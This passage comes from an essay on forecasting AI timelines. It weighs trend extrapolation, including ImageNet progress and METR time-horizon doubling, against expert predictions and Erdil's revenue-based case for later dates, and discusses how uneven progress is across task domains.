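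The 2012 result shows how such a forecaster should react. Suppose a one-year fall in error of a third or more had a 25% chance of occurring in 2012 if a speed-up was coming, 2% if the trend was continuing and 1% if progress was slowing. Multiplying these by the original weights gives 0.050, 0.009 and 0.0035. The probability of a speed-up therefore rises from 20% to 0.050/0.0625, or 80%.

An update that large makes sense only if the measurement is good. The contest used 100,000 test pictures, so chance is unlikely to have shifted the network's 16.4% by more than a quarter of a point. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who later joined METR, predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. She started from a model with a horizon of about five hours, extended the long-run trend to somewhat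 under 20 hours, and added a little in case progress had sped up. By March she thought this forecast was much too low, because a newer model had come out at about 12 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). But the 95% interval on that result ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is too wide to distinguish a change in the trend from noise in the test.

### Why not ask an expert?

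Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, give a general reason to doubt that people who work on AI can choose these weights well. Experts judge well when they do similar tasks repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right. People who predict the arrival of human-level AI are forecasting an event that has never happened, and they usually get no feedback.

Armstrong and Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, going back to the 1950s. Experts' dates often differed by fifty years. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 by non-experts (39%). Fifteen predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. They also checked the joke that experts expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying, and found little support for it. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they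 could test fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

The comparison between experts and amateurs needs some care, since *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* (Muehlhauser, 2015) cites an AI Impacts page about an error in the study. The disagreement between experts is harder to dismiss. Most of them must be far wrong, although their combined range could still be informative. Muehlhauser suggests that the forecasts cluster because people with no idea when a technology will arrive may feel that anything under ten years is too soon and anything over fifty sounds overconfident.

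Armstrong and Sotala separate progress by "grind", meaning steady work and money, from progress by insight. People predict the first kind fairly well. Their example of insight was the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians seldom tried to predict when it would be proved. AI helped to prove it 14 years later. AlexNet falls between the two, because its main idea was decades old but almost nobody had seen that more grind would make it work.

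Trends are unreliable, but expert judgement looks even less reliable. Muehlhauser cites a large review of old technology forecasts, which suggested that extending measured trends was usually more accurate than relying on experts. It makes sense to start a forecast from the trend and use experts for narrower questions, such as whether a rival method is about to become practical.

### A doubling every 3.6 months

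METR's time horizons are the most widely discussed trend in current timeline forecasts. In January, METR (2026) put the doubling time from 2019 to 2025 at 196 days. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated 185 days for 2024 and 135 for 2025. By November 2026 the doubling time was about 3.6 months, or 110 days, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They estimated that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. That is close to Cotra's original 24 hours, but the comparison is loose because METR had changed the tasks.

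Going from 27 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes log₂(2,000/27) = 6.2 doublings. Models would get there in autumn 2028 if each doubling takes 3.6 months, or in mid-2030 if each takes seven. At these speeds, even a large error in the doubling time moves the date by only a year or two, which is less than almost any result in the vision record would shift a forecast.

The doubling time also seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take over each task and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but an error that size is only 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months. It remains untested whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the human times for those tasks too short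 and throw off the doubling time as well.

Time horizons are harder to translate into actual work. METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs and that its task times reflect how long a new employee or freelancer would take, rather than someone who already knows the project. A 50% success rate is also a low standard. If a model had the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, a 50% horizon of 27 hours would mean an 80% horizon of 8.7 hours and a 99% horizon of 23 minutes (27 hours × log₂(1/0.99)). METR fits a different curve for software, so these are rough figures, but they show why a model can complete long tasks and still be unfit for a job where mistakes are expensive.

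Company data also suggest a large gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with results that OpenAI and Google had published on their employees' tasks. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's for the same models. For the best model available in September 2026, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours, 133 times the central OpenAI estimate of about 12 minutes. These figures are Naam's reconstructions, not METR's measurements, and some of the employees' tasks may have been impossible for anyone.

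If benchmark horizons are always 33 times too long, horizons on real work lag by five doublings, or only 18 months at the current pace. But if real horizons grow more slowly than benchmark horizons, the lag keeps growing, and a forecaster can learn very little about jobs from the benchmark trend. Naam believes the gap is widening, but his evidence covers June to October 2026, which is too short to tell. Repeating the internal measurements for another year or two would settle the question.

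### Erdil's case for later dates

Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the study of algorithmic progress in vision, objects to short timelines by asking which trend people are extending. No benchmark measures the ability to do all remote work, meaning jobs that people can do from home. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Epoch AI, 2025), he argues that revenue is more reliable, and he prefers Nvidia's because it comes from most buyers of AI chips.

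Erdil first estimates what remote work is worth. American workers receive about 60% of national income, and jobs that people can do from home make up 46% of wages, or $7.4 trillion a year. Scaling this up to the world, and allowing for fewer such jobs elsewhere, gives about $20 trillion. If Nvidia's revenue keeps growing at a constant percentage, it reaches $20 trillion in seven or eight years. But since early 2023 its yearly revenue had grown by roughly the same amount each quarter, $20 billion. At that pace, reaching $20 trillion takes a thousand quarters, or 250 years. Erdil considers this far too pessimistic, but as with ImageNet, the same record gives completely different dates depending on the scale used to extend it.

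Erdil settles on a curve in between, where the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling. If revenue needed to double seven times and the first doubling took a year, constant growth would take seven years. With the slowdown, each doubling would take 1/0.7 times as long as the one before, for a total of 26 years. He cites the internet industry as a precedent. Its revenue doubled about every year in the 1990s and has doubled at most twice since, after adjusting for inflation. His median forecast for full automation of remote work was about 20 years, with a 30% chance within ten.

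He also made a forecast from inputs, estimating that in 20 years, at current rates of improvement, $10 trillion a year would buy chips capable of 10²⁶ operations a second, around ten times his estimate for all human brains together. Like Moravec's calculation from the retina, this forecast assumes that machines need roughly as much computation as the people they replace.

Erdil is right that a rising benchmark score needs a link to the work being forecast, but so does his own measure, Nvidia's revenue. That revenue reflects what companies spend on chips in the hope of future profits, and it can boom or collapse without any change in what AI can do. His expectation of a slowdown also relies heavily on one earlier industry. Since he wrote, progress in capability has sped up, at least on software tasks, while growth in chip sales has slowed to about 2.5-fold a year, so his forecast has been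 more accurate for inputs than for capability.

The main disagreement is over whether AI can speed up its own development before it has automated much of the economy. Erdil thought a dramatic acceleration unlikely because researchers also need chips for experiments. He gave only about a 10% chance that algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold within the decade with little growth in chips. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined internal company evidence. Progress on Anthropic's own capability index had accelerated 1.9-fold since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought AI had probably caused much of this acceleration but found no decisive proof, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered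 most informative.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks that a twofold speed-up rules out the strongest claims about a shortage of chips, but not a shortage that starts to limit progress later, which seems about right. A twofold speed-up is much smaller than the tenfold one Erdil doubted, but it should still lead us to give more weight to a speed-up and have less confidence in his 20-year median.

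### How far does vision speak for the rest of AI?

Vision and language models now use similar networks, run on the same chips and draw on the same research budgets. Neural networks brought large gains in speech recognition shortly before AlexNet, and in language later. A change in the cost of chips or in how developers train networks would probably affect all three fields, which is the best reason to let progress in vision influence a wider AI forecast. The large area of the brain devoted to sight is a much weaker reason, because we can't infer from it how long the remaining abilities will take to build.

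METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) measures how uneven progress can be:

| Kind of task | Time horizon in early 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's driver-assistance software | No comparable figure | About 20 months |
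| Questions about videos | Not meaningful | Not meaningful |

None of these trends was clearly slowing down, which is evidence against a general stall. But their rates differ widely. Going from one minute to an eight-hour day requires 8.9 doublings, which would take a little over two years at three months per doubling and nearly fifteen years at 20 months per doubling.

The driving figure is the weakest. METR took the average distance between driver takeovers from surveys and tracking apps, converted it into time by assuming 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways, and multiplied by ln 2. (If the risk of failure is constant, a car that averages an hour between takeovers has a 50% chance of going 42 minutes without one.) Drivers may switch the software on only where they expect it to work, and METR had no usable data from Waymo, which it thought was probably far ahead. Many of the other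 benchmarks lacked human timings, so METR estimated them. It also suspects that researchers publish benchmarks mainly in areas where progress is about to happen, which would make every trend look faster.

Video questions had no usable time horizon because longer videos were hardly more difficult. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for clips under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, although nobody would trust the model to watch a security camera all day. The time people take is a poor measure of difficulty in perception, since they recognise a chair instantly whether it is easy or hard for a machine. METR named ImageNet as a benchmark it would like to analyse in this way, but the dispute about time horizons has so far used little evidence from vision.

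Many jobs have no benchmark. METR notes that management and nursing are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, and its data hardly cover the skills they need. Its recent attempts to test judgement produced mixed results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But the newest models had improved at designing evaluations, from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year.

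Machines can't do a whole job until they have every skill it requires, so the date depends on the slowest skill to develop. If a nurse's work required five abilities, and each had an independent 80% chance of reaching human level by 2035, the chance of having all five by then would be 33% (0.8⁵). If one common cause drove all five, it could be as high as 80%. A good vision trend can therefore help estimate the earliest date at which machines could do a job that depends on sight, but they may take much longer to develop the dexterity, the judgement or some other ability that nobody has yet thought to test.
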